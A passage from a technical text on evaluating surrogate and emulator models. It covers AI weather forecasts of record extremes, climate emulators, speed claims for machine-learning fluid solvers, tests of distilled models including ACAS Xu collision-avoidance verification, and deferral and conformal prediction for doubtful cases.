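Two papers from October 2026 dispute the idea of a cap. The AI models in the test learned by minimising squared error, which trains a model to output the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the best possible forecast for a town is a bell curve centred on 38°C with a standard deviation of 2°C, and the local record is 40°C. An ideal model trained this way would forecast 38°C. The temperature passes 40°C about 16% of the time, and on those days the forecast is too low by 3.1°C on average. On days above 42°C, it is too low by 4.7°C on average. The error grows with the margin over the record even though the model outputs the correct average. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) argues for this reason that growing underprediction doesn't prove a failure to extrapolate.

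HRES is a single simulation, so it isn't pulled towards the average. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) found that HRES's forecasts for heat records in 2022 were hotter than the average of ECMWF's physics ensemble in more than 80% of cases, and had much smaller errors overall. The physics ensemble's average would therefore have failed this kind of test too.

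Zhang and colleagues anticipated part of the objection. They also compared how well each model balanced hits against false alarms, and separately examined events that both GraphCast and HRES had forecast as records. HRES performed better in both analyses.

But the result also depends on which dataset is treated as the true weather. The main comparison scored the AI models against ERA5 but scored HRES against ECMWF's operational analysis, the estimate of current conditions that HRES starts from. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the 2020 test on a coarser grid, using the same reference for every model. For two-day forecasts of temperature records, all three AI models had smaller errors than HRES when ERA5 was the reference, but HRES had the smallest errors when the reference was ECMWF's analysis. For wind records, HRES had smaller errors than the AI models with either reference, so the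 evidence against these AI models is stronger for wind than for heat or cold.

### AI forecasts that give probabilities

Newer AI models produce an ensemble, a set of possible forecasts whose spread indicates the uncertainty. Warning services need this more than a single best guess. Wessel and colleagues compared two such models from Google, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on heat in 2022. The table shows how often record heat exceeded every forecast in the ensemble.

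| Ensemble | Missed records, judged by ECMWF's analysis | Missed records, judged by weather stations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physics | 39–45% | 62–63% |
| Physics, with statistical correction | 9–16% | – |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 50–52% |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | 50–52% |

Weather services routinely correct their raw forecasts statistically, and on this measure the correction removed the physics model's disadvantage, but partly by making it predict records too often. On the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened, WeatherNext 2 improved on the raw physics ensemble by 24% for records three days ahead, WeatherGen by 21%, and the corrected physics ensemble by 14%.

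The station results are the most independent evidence, because neither AI model trained directly on station data. The AI models led here too, but even they completely missed about half of the station records. With ERA5 as the reference, their lead was no longer consistent. ERA5 contained 622,799 heat records for 2022 and ECMWF's analysis contained 795,818, but only 317,268 appeared in both.

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on the same year. Their score covers only the part of the forecast beyond the old record and penalises both misses and false alarms. When scored against ERA5, all four beat the physics ensemble in two-day forecasts, by 18% to 34% for heat and 34% to 41% for cold. In ten-day forecasts, the lead shrank to 2% to 10% for heat and 9% to 17% for cold. In two-day wind forecasts, three of the models were 16% to 19% better than the physics ensemble, while the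 fourth, a deliberately small one, was 29% worse.

For heat, the AI models' lead grew as the threshold moved further above the old record, the opposite of what a cap would produce. But only 28 cases passed the furthest threshold, and much of the gain came from days when no record was broken. With the threshold at the old record, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement came from giving less probability to records that didn't happen. Fewer false alarms are valuable, but a city mainly worried about being caught unprepared would need to check the missed records separately.

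These results weaken the claim that AI models in general can't forecast unprecedented heat. But they don't show that the models can extrapolate to conditions unlike any in their training data, because a record temperature in London may be normal for a summer day in Madrid, and the models trained on data from both cities.

### AI models in hurricane forecasting

The US National Hurricane Center began using AI models as guidance during the 2025 season, after testing them with its partners, according to the National Weather Service. One of these models was from Google DeepMind. According to slides from NOAA, the centre's parent agency, the DeepMind model's track forecasts for Hurricane Melissa that year were comparable to or slightly better than the official forecasts, and considerably better than those of every other individual model.

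*The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (WPLG Local 10, 2026) reports that DeepMind's model was leading again in September. A month later, Hurricane Isaias struck near Destin, Florida. Conventional models had first pointed towards south-eastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's pointed to the western Florida Panhandle from the start (Meszaros, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, 2026).

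Zhang and colleagues note that AI models have tended to underestimate the strength of the most intense storms, even when they predict the storms' paths well. DeepMind's model seems to be an exception, since a hurricane researcher quoted by Meszaros ranks it among the best for both path and strength. Forecasters use it alongside other models, so its record is good evidence that it improves their forecasts but weaker evidence of how well it would do alone. Most AI weather models still take their starting conditions from a physics-based system, so a weather service can't yet switch that system off.

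### Climate emulators and natural variability

Climate emulators are surrogate models trained on a climate model's output. Planners use them to estimate the effects of emission pathways that nobody has had the computing time to simulate.

Lütjens, Ferrari and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of internal variability on benchmarking deep learning climate emulators*, a paper published in a journal in 2025, compared neural emulators with a much older method called linear pattern scaling. It consists of two straight-line fits:

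global temperature = a + b × (total CO₂ emitted so far)

local value = c + d × (global temperature)

Each location has its own c and d. The whole emulator has about 28,000 parameters, while ClimaX, the network previously cited as best on a standard benchmark, has 108 million. The table shows their errors for local conditions in 2080–2100, relative to the climate model (lower is better).

| Variable | Linear emulator | ClimaX |
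| --- | --- | --- |
| Temperature | 0.079 | 0.085 |
| Rain and snow | 1.87 | 2.19 |
| Heavy rain and snow | 2.25 | 2.68 |
| Difference between day and night temperatures | 8.02 | 6.69 |

The linear emulator scored better than the other emulator on three of the four variables. It scored worse on the fourth, which depends strongly on aerosols such as soot, which it doesn't take as input. The benchmark also scores global averages and a combined measure, and each emulator did better on six of the twelve scores overall. The linear emulator's results are still remarkable for such a simple method, especially for rainfall, which doesn't respond linearly to warming.

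Part of the explanation is natural variability. If researchers run a climate model twice with the same emissions and slightly different starting weather, one run may have a wet decade where the other has a dry one. The emulator is meant to predict the average effect of the emissions, so the benchmark averages three runs per pathway. Averaging n independent runs divides the random variation by √n, so three runs still leave 58% of it. A flexible network can fit the remaining wet and dry spells as if the emissions had caused them, while a straight line is too simple to fit them.

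Lütjens and colleagues tested this with another climate model that had 50 runs for each pathway. Averaging those runs leaves only 14% of the variation. They trained the linear emulator and a network with 485,000 parameters on averages of different numbers of runs, then tested both against the average of all 50. With three runs, the linear emulator predicted local rainfall better. The two were equally accurate at about six runs, and with 50 the network's error was about 5% lower. For local temperature, the linear emulator was more accurate at every number of runs, and with 50 its error was 0.099°C, compared with 0.135°C for the network.

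The network came out ahead on rainfall in some random sets of three runs, so the ranking on the original benchmark may have been partly luck. Teams comparing emulators should therefore first check how much the simulation's own runs differ from one another. More runs would help, but the researchers estimate that five runs of a single 250-year pathway on a higher-resolution version of the model would cost about $325,000 in cloud computing.

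### Climates outside the training range

The benchmark's test pathway lies between milder and more severe pathways in the training data, so the emulators only had to interpolate. A team can often arrange this on purpose. In *An EOF-Based Emulator of Means and Covariances of Monthly Climate Fields*, Geogdzhayev, Souza and colleagues (2026) trained their emulator on the historical period and a high-warming pathway, which together span the widest range of global temperatures, then tested it on two milder futures. They warn against using it outside that temperature range.

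A reanalysis covers only past weather, so it can't provide training examples from a hotter future climate. Zhang and colleagues suggest filling this gap by adding simulated extremes to the training data of AI weather models. An earlier model forecast tropical cyclones better when its training data included such storms.

In *No Epoch Like the Present*, Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues (2026) propose using the seasons to help judge whether emulators trained on today's climate will work in a warmer one. They trained up to 200 small networks per region on data from the cooler season to predict monthly rainfall, then tested them on the warmer season. They also trained the same designs on 1979–1988 and tested them on 2019–2025. In three of four regions, the designs that performed better after the change of season also performed better after the change of climate. The test requires no new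 simulations, though a good result can't rule out failure in a much hotter world.

Building physics into an emulator helps up to a point. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues found that leading hybrid emulators, which combine a physics model with learned components, still performed significantly worse when the season changed. Dividing the learned part along physical lines improved results on unfamiliar seasons and only slightly reduced accuracy on familiar ones. NeuralGCM is a hybrid that computes large-scale air movements with conventional equations and uses a neural network for the rest. *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which NeuralGCM reproduced several expected effects of warming the sea surface by 1°C or 2°C, but departed from physical predictions at 4°C.

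### Speed claims for fluid simulations

Engineers have a simple alternative to an emulator, which is to run the original simulation on a coarser grid. It gives up some accuracy for speed, as an emulator does, and it still follows the physical equations. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, examined how often researchers make that comparison fairly when they use machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow. They set two rules:

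- The comparison must be at equal accuracy or equal running time. Otherwise a slow, precise solver could look a thousand times slower than a rougher version of itself.
- The conventional solver must be an efficient one for the problem.

A review found 82 papers that compared machine learning with a conventional solver on speed or the amount of computation needed, and 76 of them claimed that machine learning did better. Of those 76, 60 (79%) broke at least one rule for fair comparison, two were doubtful, and 14 made a fair comparison. Those 14 tended to report smaller gains.

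McGreivy and Hakim then used stronger conventional solvers to repeat the comparisons from ten papers. The conventional solver outperformed the surrogate in seven. The table shows five of the ten.

| Problem | Published result for machine learning | Result against a stronger solver |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two-dimensional fluid flow | 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| Two-dimensional fluid flow, another method | 80 times faster | Slightly slower |
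| A substance carried along by a flow | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Burgers' equation, a simple model of shock waves | 1,000 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Poisson's equation, used to compute pressure | 12 times faster | 35 to 500 times slower |

In the first case, the machine-learning method was less accurate than the solver it was compared with, which used a 64-by-64-point grid. A different solver could match the method's accuracy with only 7 by 7 cells. A sevenfold speed-up is still useful, but it might not justify using a model that could fail on unfamiliar flows.

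The published record probably also leaves out many failures. McGreivy and Hakim looked at 60 papers on a type of neural solver that specialists know to be slower than conventional ones. Only five mentioned relative speed or compute use in the abstract, compared with 61 of the 76 papers that claimed an advantage.

The ten repeated cases were mostly well-known papers on simple one- and two-dimensional problems, not a random sample. The search for papers ended in April 2023, and the review left out weather and climate, where AI models have beaten leading physics forecasts in many comparisons. Its two rules still apply to any emulator. So does its point that published speed-ups usually leave out the simulation runs and training needed to build the emulator. An emulator that takes 1,000 runs to train saves computing time only after it has replaced more than 1,000 others.

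## Testing a surrogate before it is used

A surrogate's published accuracy and speed come from cases that its developers chose, often with a different use in mind. A hospital, bank or aircraft maker therefore needs tests of its own. A sensible order is:

1. State the decision the surrogate will serve and what each kind of error would cost.
2. Choose measures that reflect those costs.
3. Compare the surrogate with baselines, including a model that never learned from the target.
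4. Measure it separately for groups of people and for rare cases.
5. Test it on inputs that differ from the transfer data.
6. Search deliberately for failures.
7. Report what it lost compared with the target model.

### From the decision to the measures

Testing a surrogate requires a purpose specific enough to show the consequences of each error. "Choosing which patients a nurse phones in the week after discharge" is specific enough, but "predicting risk" is too vague. If the hospital's surrogate tree misses a patient, she gets no call and may get worse at home, whereas flagging someone unnecessarily takes up perhaps 15 minutes of the nurse's time.

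Suppose the hospital considers one missed patient as bad as 20 unnecessary calls. The tree misses 400 patients the risk model flags and adds 100 calls the model would not prompt, which together are as bad as 8,100 unnecessary calls. A second tree misses 100 patients and adds 900 calls, which are as bad as 2,900. The second tree is much better for this purpose, although its overall fidelity is 90% and the first tree's is 95%. This calculation treats the risk model's flags as correct, so the team should repeat it with patients' actual outcomes where it has them.

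The right measure also depends on how staff use the output. A nurse who works down a ranked list needs the patients in the right order, while a doctor who acts on "30% risk" needs good calibration. The team should set a pass mark for each measure before it sees any results, because almost any surrogate will do well on one measure if there are enough to choose from.

### Why raw agreement misleads

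In the earlier example, two unrelated models with 75% and 95% accuracy had to agree on at least 70% of cases, because between them they could be wrong on at most 30%. A third unrelated model, with 55% accuracy, could agree with the 95% model on at most 60% of cases. If we judged by agreement alone, the 75% model would look like a better copy than the 55% model, even though neither is a copy of the 95% model.

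The team should therefore include the control that Stanton and colleagues propose, a second student distilled from an unrelated teacher. If the original student agrees with its teacher on 94% of cases and the control student agrees with that same teacher on 92%, only 2 percentage points of that agreement come from copying the teacher. If a hospital got this result, a clinical trial of the teacher would not be much better evidence about the student than about any other model of similar accuracy.

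A hospital that bought its risk model can't train a second one, but it could train a model of the student's size directly on patients' outcomes and check how often that model agrees with the risk model. This is a weaker control, because the new model differs from the student in how it learned as well as in what it learned from. Agreement with the risk model on its known mistakes is also informative, because it can't result from both models being right.

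### Groups and rare cases

The team needs separate fidelity figures for each group, because fidelity differed between groups in income and bar exam predictions. But these figures are unreliable for small groups. If a surrogate matches the target on 27 of 30 patients with a rare disease, its measured fidelity is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 73% to 98%. With 270 matches out of 300, the interval runs from about 86% to 93%.

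If 3% of patients have the disease, a random sample would need about 10,000 patients to include 300 who have it. The team can use fewer records by deliberately selecting patients with the disease. This is fairly easy for fidelity tests, which need only the target model's output for each record. Accuracy tests need the patient's eventual outcome, so for rare diseases the hospital may know how closely the surrogate copies the target long before it knows how often either is right.

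### Shifted inputs and harmless changes

The team should also hold back whole blocks of data, such as the most recent year or one hospital site, and test the surrogate on those. With a random split, the test cases resemble the transfer data, which hides the kind of failure that some forecasting models showed in record-breaking weather.

Another approach is to change an input in a way that shouldn't affect the answer, then check whether it does. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing, and it's useful when nobody knows the right answer. A hospital could convert a patient's weight and its unit label from pounds to kilograms, list her medicines in a different order, or write "myocardial infarction" instead of "heart attack". If the target model's output stays the same and the student's changes, the student has lost some of the target's stability.

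In *A Metamorphic Testing Perspective on Knowledge Distillation for Language Models of Code*, Awal, Rochan and Roy (2025) compared distilled student models with their teachers, CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, at spotting code with security flaws and recognising pairs of code fragments that do the same thing. The students scored about as well as their teachers on ordinary code. The researchers then renamed variables and functions to mislead the models without changing what the code does. In the worst case, the student's performance fell by 285% more than the teacher's. If the teacher had lost 10 points, the student would have lost 38.5.

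They also built a testing tool, MetaCompress, that gives the same unaltered code to both models and checks four relations between their outputs, covering whether the predicted labels match, whether the probabilities are close and whether the two models are similarly calibrated. The tool found discrepancies of up to 62% that did not show up in accuracy scores. Two models can give different probabilities and still make the same decision, so this doesn't mean that 62% of the answers were wrong. Both headline figures are also maximums, so typical results would be lower.

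A separate study, Panichella's *Metamorphic-Based Many-Objective Distillation of LLMs for Code-related Tasks*, found the same weakness. It reports that minor changes, such as replacing parameter names with synonyms, made compressed models 440% more likely than the originals (5.4 times as likely) to misjudge whether two code fragments match. To fix this, Panichella makes stability under such changes one of the goals of distillation. According to Awal and colleagues, the method also trains the student on the teacher's outputs for altered code and assumes that those outputs are correct. A hospital using this approach would first have to check that its teacher model handles altered records well.

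### A collision-avoidance table becomes 45 networks

Searching for failures tests a surrogate more fully than any fixed set of test cases. The most thorough example is from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Once a second, it issues one of five advisories: turn left or right at 1.5 or 3 degrees a second, or "clear of conflict". An early prototype looked up each advisory in a table of scores for 120 million situations, each defined by seven quantities, including the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), both aircraft's speeds, and the time until they would be at the same altitude.

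The table took up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for older aircraft computers. *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Lopez and colleagues, 2016) replaced it with a neural network about a thousandth of the size. Ordinary training on squared error preserved only 72% to 74% of the table's turn advisories. Giving extra weight to errors that could change which advisory scored best raised this to between 90% and 94%. The best advisory changed in only 2.07% of all situations, so the network was less faithful on turns, the advisories that prevent collisions, than its overall fidelity of about 98% suggests.

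They then simulated 1.5 million encounters with realistic sensor errors, counting as a collision any near miss in which the aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally without a safe vertical gap. The collision probability was 1.55 in 10,000 with the table and 1.27 in 10,000 with the network. Another compression method changed the best advisory in 6% of situations, yet its collision rate of 1.30 in 10,000 was also lower than the table's, because it issued turns in 65% of encounters, compared with 55% for the table. Only the simulated flights showed that fidelity to the table was a poor guide to safety.

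A later design used 45 smaller networks, one for each combination of previous advisory (five options) and time until the aircraft reach the same altitude (nine values). Together they take up less than 3 megabytes.

### Proofs about one advisory and about a whole flight

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a property holds for every input in some range, instead of testing a sample. *Reluplex* (2017), an early verification tool, checked the ACAS Xu networks one advisory at a time. A typical property is that the output must be a turn if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching.

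*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) describes such properties as only sanity checks. A series of advisories that each look reasonable can still end in a collision, because the aircraft keep moving and the networks issue a new advisory every second. A safety proof has to include the aircraft's motion, and *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) noted that nobody had such a proof for every starting position.

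Julian and Kochenderfer's own method works forwards in time. It divides the space of possible encounters into small cells, finds every advisory the networks could issue in each cell, and calculates which cells the aircraft could reach a second later. If no sequence of cells leads to a collision, the system is safe. For a simplified system with both aircraft at fixed speeds, they proved that the aircraft would stay at least 1,046 feet apart.

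The proof failed when the researchers allowed slightly more variation in how fast the aircraft turn, and also when they allowed sensor errors of up to 5% of the distance to the intruder. But the forward method overestimates where the aircraft can go, so a failed proof doesn't show that a collision is possible.

### Searching backwards from a collision

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) worked backward from collisions. They assumed conditions that favoured the system: perfect sensors, an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, and a drone that follows every advisory instantly and exactly. If the networks fail even then, sensor errors and slow reactions can't be the cause.

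Their method depends on rounding the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings before they reach the networks. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) had introduced this idea for checking single advisories. Rounding leaves a finite number of possible inputs, so a computer can simply run the networks on each one that matters. The search then has five steps:

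1. Divide all possible collisions into small blocks. With positions rounded to 500 feet, speeds to 100 feet per second and headings to 1.5 degrees, there were 1,267,200 blocks.
2. For each block, calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, given the drone's last advisory.
3. Run the networks on every rounded situation in that earlier region, and keep those in which they would really have issued that advisory.
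4. Repeat, second by second. If no situations remain, the collision is unreachable. If the aircraft end up more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active, the search has found a complete path to a collision.
5. Replay that path on the original networks without rounding. If there is no collision, use finer rounding and search again.

The search usually found a collision in the original networks within a minute. In one case, a drone flying at 140 feet per second met an intruder flying at 1,113. The networks called for a turn as soon as the intruder came within range, but the drone was too slow to get out of the way. A longer range might prevent this kind of collision.

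The second case is more worrying because the system caused the collision. A fast intruder was approaching from behind, and the drone was already moving clear of its path. The networks then issued a long series of right turns that brought the drone back into the path, and the aircraft passed about 250 feet apart. A lower average collision rate doesn't rule out this kind of failure, because a system can prevent more collisions than it causes.

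A jump in the networks' angle input probably caused a third collision. The angle to the intruder runs from −180 to 180 degrees, so it jumps from one end of the range to the other when the intruder passes directly behind the drone. When this happened, a few seconds before the collision, the advisory switched from a gentle left turn to a sharp right one. Any team whose surrogate takes angles, times of day or dates as inputs should test values on both sides of such a jump.

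Bak and Tran also looked for conditions in which they could prove safety. With the drone flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, the search checked 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes and found no path to a collision. This proof covers the version with rounded inputs, so it applies only if the operator also installs the rounding step. The speed range is also narrow and close to the speed of sound, while the system was meant to work from 100 feet per second upwards. At 964 feet per second, just below the range, the original networks failed again.

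### How many random tests a rare failure needs

For comparison, Bak and Tran ran random simulations under the same favourable assumptions. They ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulations each with the aircraft at the same altitude throughout, and another 100 batches of the same size with them starting at different altitudes.

If each run has a probability p of failing, the number of runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure is

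n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

| | Same altitude | Different altitudes at first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average unsafe runs per 1.5 million | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing one | About 263,000 | About 64 million |
| Fastest drone in any unsafe random run | 452 ft/s | 343 ft/s |
| Fastest drone in a collision from the backward search | 882 ft/s | 964 ft/s |

At the lower rate, a single batch of 1.5 million runs would show no failures about 93% of the time. Even all 150 million runs of each type missed the collisions involving fast drones. The random runs drew every allowed speed and angle equally often, so these rates don't estimate how often a drone would collide in service.

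By the same formula, a team that sees no failures in n cases can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about 3/n, or 0.3% for 1,000 patients. If a student gives a dangerous answer to one patient in 10,000, a test on 1,000 patients will miss the problem about 90% of the time.

A hospital can't use the backward search directly, because the method needs exact rules for how one situation leads to the next and relies on each network having only a few inputs. But the hospital can still start from the failure. It could list the errors it most wants to avoid, such as a low score for a patient with sepsis, and have software vary realistic records until the student makes one of those errors and the target model doesn't. Doctors could then judge which of the resulting cases are plausible. Even if the search finds no more faults, some may remain.

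### Whether the original table would have failed too

Bak and Tran didn't test the table on their collision cases, so their results don't establish that compression caused the failures. In Julian and colleagues' simulations with sensor errors, the table had more collisions than the network. They describe one encounter in which the table's late change of direction led to a collision that the network avoided.

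The best direct comparison uses a related prototype for small drones. *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance* (Irfan, Julian and colleagues, 2020) applies the forward method to both a table and the networks trained on it, at one pair of fixed speeds. The networks' best advisory matched the table's in 94.4% of situations. The figures below are the smallest separations the method could guarantee. Any separation under 500 feet counts as a collision.

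| Encounter | Table | Networks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Different altitudes at first, exact turns | 781 ft | 1,000 ft |
| Different altitudes at first, turn rates off by up to 0.1° per second | 410 ft | 819 ft |
| Same altitude, exact turns | 2,756 ft | 2,601 ft |
| Same altitude, turn rates off by up to 0.3° per second | 541 ft | 993 ft |

The networks had the larger guaranteed separation in three of these four comparisons, so compression doesn't seem to have made this system less safe. Because the method overestimates where aircraft can go, the 410-foot figure doesn't prove that the table would allow a collision.

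In the larger system, the table probably shares some of the networks' faults. Its range was presumably no longer than theirs, so a slow drone would have had the same problem with a fast intruder. The sudden switch when the angle jumps looks more like a product of compression, since nothing in a network's design forces it to treat −180 and 180 degrees as the same direction. Replaying each collision with the table in control would show which faults they share. If the table also fails, the developers need to correct it before they train new networks. If it doesn't, they need to change the networks or their inputs. The findings concern an early prototype and don't show that later versions of ACAS Xu are unsafe.

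### Reporting what was lost

The last step is to write down what the surrogate lost, including anything the team didn't measure. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, a 2026 position paper by Wenshuo Wang, argues that developers of distilled models should do this routinely. Wang describes distillation as a lossy projection. Just as a ball and a cylinder can cast the same round shadow, a student and a teacher can have the same test score but differ in ways the test doesn't measure.

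For any ability c that the main score leaves out, such as knowing when to decline a question, Wang would measure the loss directly:

loss for ability c = average difference between the teacher's and student's behaviour, over inputs where c matters

The choice of inputs matters because ordinary questions would reveal little about when a model declines. The paper sorts the possible losses into nine types. The right-hand column below adds a test a hospital could run for each.

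| Type of loss | Possible hospital test |
| --- | --- |
| Probabilities | Compare the two models' probabilities for the second most likely diagnosis |
| Internal representations | If software uses the model to find similar patients, compare the matches |
| Limits of ability | Compare results by group, and at a new site |
| Privacy and memorisation | Try to work out whether a given patient's record was in the training data |
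| Calibration and abstention | Count confident errors and declined questions |
| Reasoning and stability | Check whether the student recovers from an early mistake in a long summary |
| Use of evidence | Check whether the records it cites support its answer |
| Safety limits | Test both harmful requests and harmless ones that sound similar |
| Rare cases and variety | Test rare diseases separately |

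Few student models need all nine tests. For assistants in high-risk fields, Wang prioritizes calibration, declining to answer, staying within scope and referring cases to someone else. Wang also recommends testing these assistants on incomplete, ambiguous and unfamiliar cases.

One objection is that this much testing is expensive. Wang accepts that a short statement is enough for a low-risk use, but asks for more when a student replaces its teacher in high-stakes work. Another objection is that the provider of a commercial teacher may reveal only the model's answers. Even then, a team can ask the same question several times or compare which requests the two models refuse. Wang also accepts that some differences are improvements, such as when a student answers harmless requests that its teacher would refuse.

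The argument is logically convincing, but the paper reports no new experiments. It includes a checklist of 50 studies that Wang says is not a systematic review, so it can't show how common these losses are in products. The proposal also sets no limits on acceptable loss, on the grounds that the limits depend on the use. That is reasonable, but it lets a developer describe a loss and then declare it acceptable. A hospital buying a student model should set its own limits before reading the developer's statement.

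### A loss statement for the hospital

Wang's template, the Distillation Loss Statement, has eight items. It is meant for distilled models but also suits other surrogates. If someone proposed using the surrogate tree in place of the risk model, the hospital could complete the template as follows.

| Item | Hospital's entry |
| --- | --- |
| Intended use | Choosing which discharged patients get a follow-up call |
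| Main score | 95% agreement with the risk model on 10,000 patients |
| Other abilities that matter | Finding high-risk patients, including those with rare diseases; equal performance across groups |
| How the team tried to preserve them | It didn't; the tree learned only from the risk model's flags |
| Difficult cases tested | The 1,000 patients the risk model flags; no tests on another site or a later year |
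| Losses found or not measured | The tree misses 400 of those 1,000 patients. Accuracy against outcomes, gaps between groups and performance on rare diseases are unknown |
| Losses accepted | The 100 extra calls, or about 25 hours of nurses' time; not the 400 missed patients |
| What users should conclude | The tree should not decide who gets a call |

The hospital would need a new statement whenever it retrained the risk model. An unchanged tree would then be a copy of a model no longer in use, and the old fidelity figures would not apply to the new model.

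## Sending doubtful cases back to the original model or to a person

The hospital's tree isn't reliable enough to choose every follow-up call, but it agrees with the risk model on 95% of patients. If software could pick out the patients on whom the two are likely to disagree, the tree could handle the rest. Deferral means passing a case from the surrogate to the target model or to a person. It requires a measure of how doubtful each case is, a threshold for deferring, and somewhere to send the deferred cases.

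### Distance from the training data

An obvious sign of trouble is an input far from anything in the training data. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

distance = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here μ is the average training input, and Σ describes how much the inputs vary and how they vary together. A patient who is fairly tall and fairly light can be far from the average on this measure, even if neither their height nor their weight is unusual by itself.

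The distance doesn't guarantee anything about the error, since a surrogate can be right about a strange input and wrong about an ordinary one. The distance also depends only on the inputs. If a new treatment changes which patients get worse at home, their records may look the same as before, so the distance won't change.

*When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver* (Thümmler and Kuroda, 2026) tests distance from the training data as a signal in a simulation of a collapsing star. A neural network replaced the solver for one slow calculation, the exchange between neutrinos and matter in each cell of the grid, and cells far from the training data went back to the solver. Distance identified large errors very well (AUC 0.996) but small ones poorly (AUC 0.66, where 0.5 is chance). The small errors had lasting effects because each output fed into the next step. In one run, the solver handled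 99.88% of cells and the simulation never crashed, but after 6,000 steps the density at the star's centre was 19.9% too low.

Deferral can also cost more time than the surrogate saves. Let r be the surrogate's running time and g the time needed to compute the signal, both as fractions of the target's running time. Deferral saves time only if the share of deferred cases is below

(1 − g − r) / (1 − r)

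In the star simulation, r was 0.17 and g was 0.39, so the limit was 53%. The actual share was typically 96.8%, and the simulation ran at 94% to 96% of its original speed. A better network barely helped, because small errors had already pushed the simulation into states that no real star reaches.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

A system can also defer cases on which networks trained from different random starting weights disagree. This doesn't guarantee that it will catch every error either, since the networks can make the same mistake. In the star simulation, disagreement identified drifting states better than distance did (an AUC of 0.96 compared with 0.91), but 94% of cells still went to the solver.

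Lakshmanan and Chopra (2026), in *Hybrid Neural World Models*, get a similar signal from a single network. The network predicts a system's state at time T in one jump and again in two jumps of T/2, and they measure the difference. On chemical waves, supersonic gas flow and a bouncing ball, this signal had an average AUC of 0.82, versus 0.77 for an ensemble of three networks. Sending the riskiest quarter of runs to the solver cut the average error by 43% to 52%, whereas sending a random quarter would cut it by about 25%. The combined system was still about three times as fast as the solver.

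The signal's AUC fell to 0.44, slightly worse than choosing at random, in one test with gravity and bounciness far outside the training range.

Deferral probably worked better here than in the star simulation because each run was a single prediction, so errors couldn't build up from step to step. The hospital's case is similar, since the tree's output for one patient doesn't become the input for the next.

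### The emulator's own variance

A Gaussian process emulator already gives a variance for each prediction, which can be used to flag doubtful cases. If its assumptions about the simulation are right, the simulation's output will be within about two standard deviations of the prediction 95% of the time. In the earlier river example, running the simulation whenever the standard deviation exceeds 0.3 m would catch the bad prediction for 200 mm of rain but miss the floodgate error at 60 mm. If engineers later built a dam upstream, the emulator's predictions would be wrong, but their variance would stay the same.

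If the simulation has random elements, sending a case back to it once gives only one more random result, so the team would need several runs to settle the doubt.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction adds a guarantee to a surrogate's predictions without assuming anything about the shape of its errors. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, set out the procedure for engineering surrogates. For a target of 90%, the simplest version is:

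1. Set aside N calibration cases that the surrogate didn't train on.
2. Measure the size of the surrogate's error on each one.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the one in position 0.9 × (N + 1), rounded up.
4. Add that error to each new prediction, and subtract it, to get a range.

With 99 calibration patients, this is the 90th smallest error. If it is 6 percentage points, a predicted risk of 30% becomes a range of 24% to 36%. Coverage is the share of ranges that contain the right value, and the guarantee is

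0.9 ≤ average coverage ≤ 0.9 + 1 / (N + 1)

If the team measures the errors against the risk model's outputs, the guarantee covers only fidelity to that model. To guarantee accuracy, the team would need to measure them against patients' actual outcomes.

Coverage is guaranteed only on average, which leaves two weaknesses. First, a calibration set may be unrepresentative by chance. With only 19 calibration patients, there is about an 8% chance that the true coverage is below 80%. Second, coverage can differ between kinds of patient. In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) applied the method to photos of skin conditions. Overall coverage met its target, but coverage was too low for melanoma and higher than necessary for harmless moles.

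For yes-or-no decisions, the method gives a set of possible answers instead of a range. Mehrtens and colleagues advise against deferring every case whose set contains both answers and accepting the rest, because the guarantee doesn't apply separately to cases with a single answer. A system could reach 90% coverage by giving both answers for 90% of patients and one wrong answer for the other 10%, in which case every answer it gave without deferring would be wrong.

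Selective classification is one recommended way to decide which cases to defer. A team uses calibration cases to find a confidence threshold above which the model's accuracy is, with high probability, at least a chosen level, and defers every case below it. This controls accuracy on the cases the model decides itself, which is what a hospital cares about, but high accuracy levels can require thousands of calibration cases.

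### Conformal prediction under distribution shift

The guarantee also requires new cases to come from the same distribution as the calibration cases, a condition that is often violated, according to *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025). A theorem in *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) shows that if the two distributions differ by at most ρ in total variation, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event, coverage falls by at most ρ. For example, if coverage was 90%, a shift of 0.05 would leave it at 85% or higher. However, a hospital rarely knows ρ, and it can be large.

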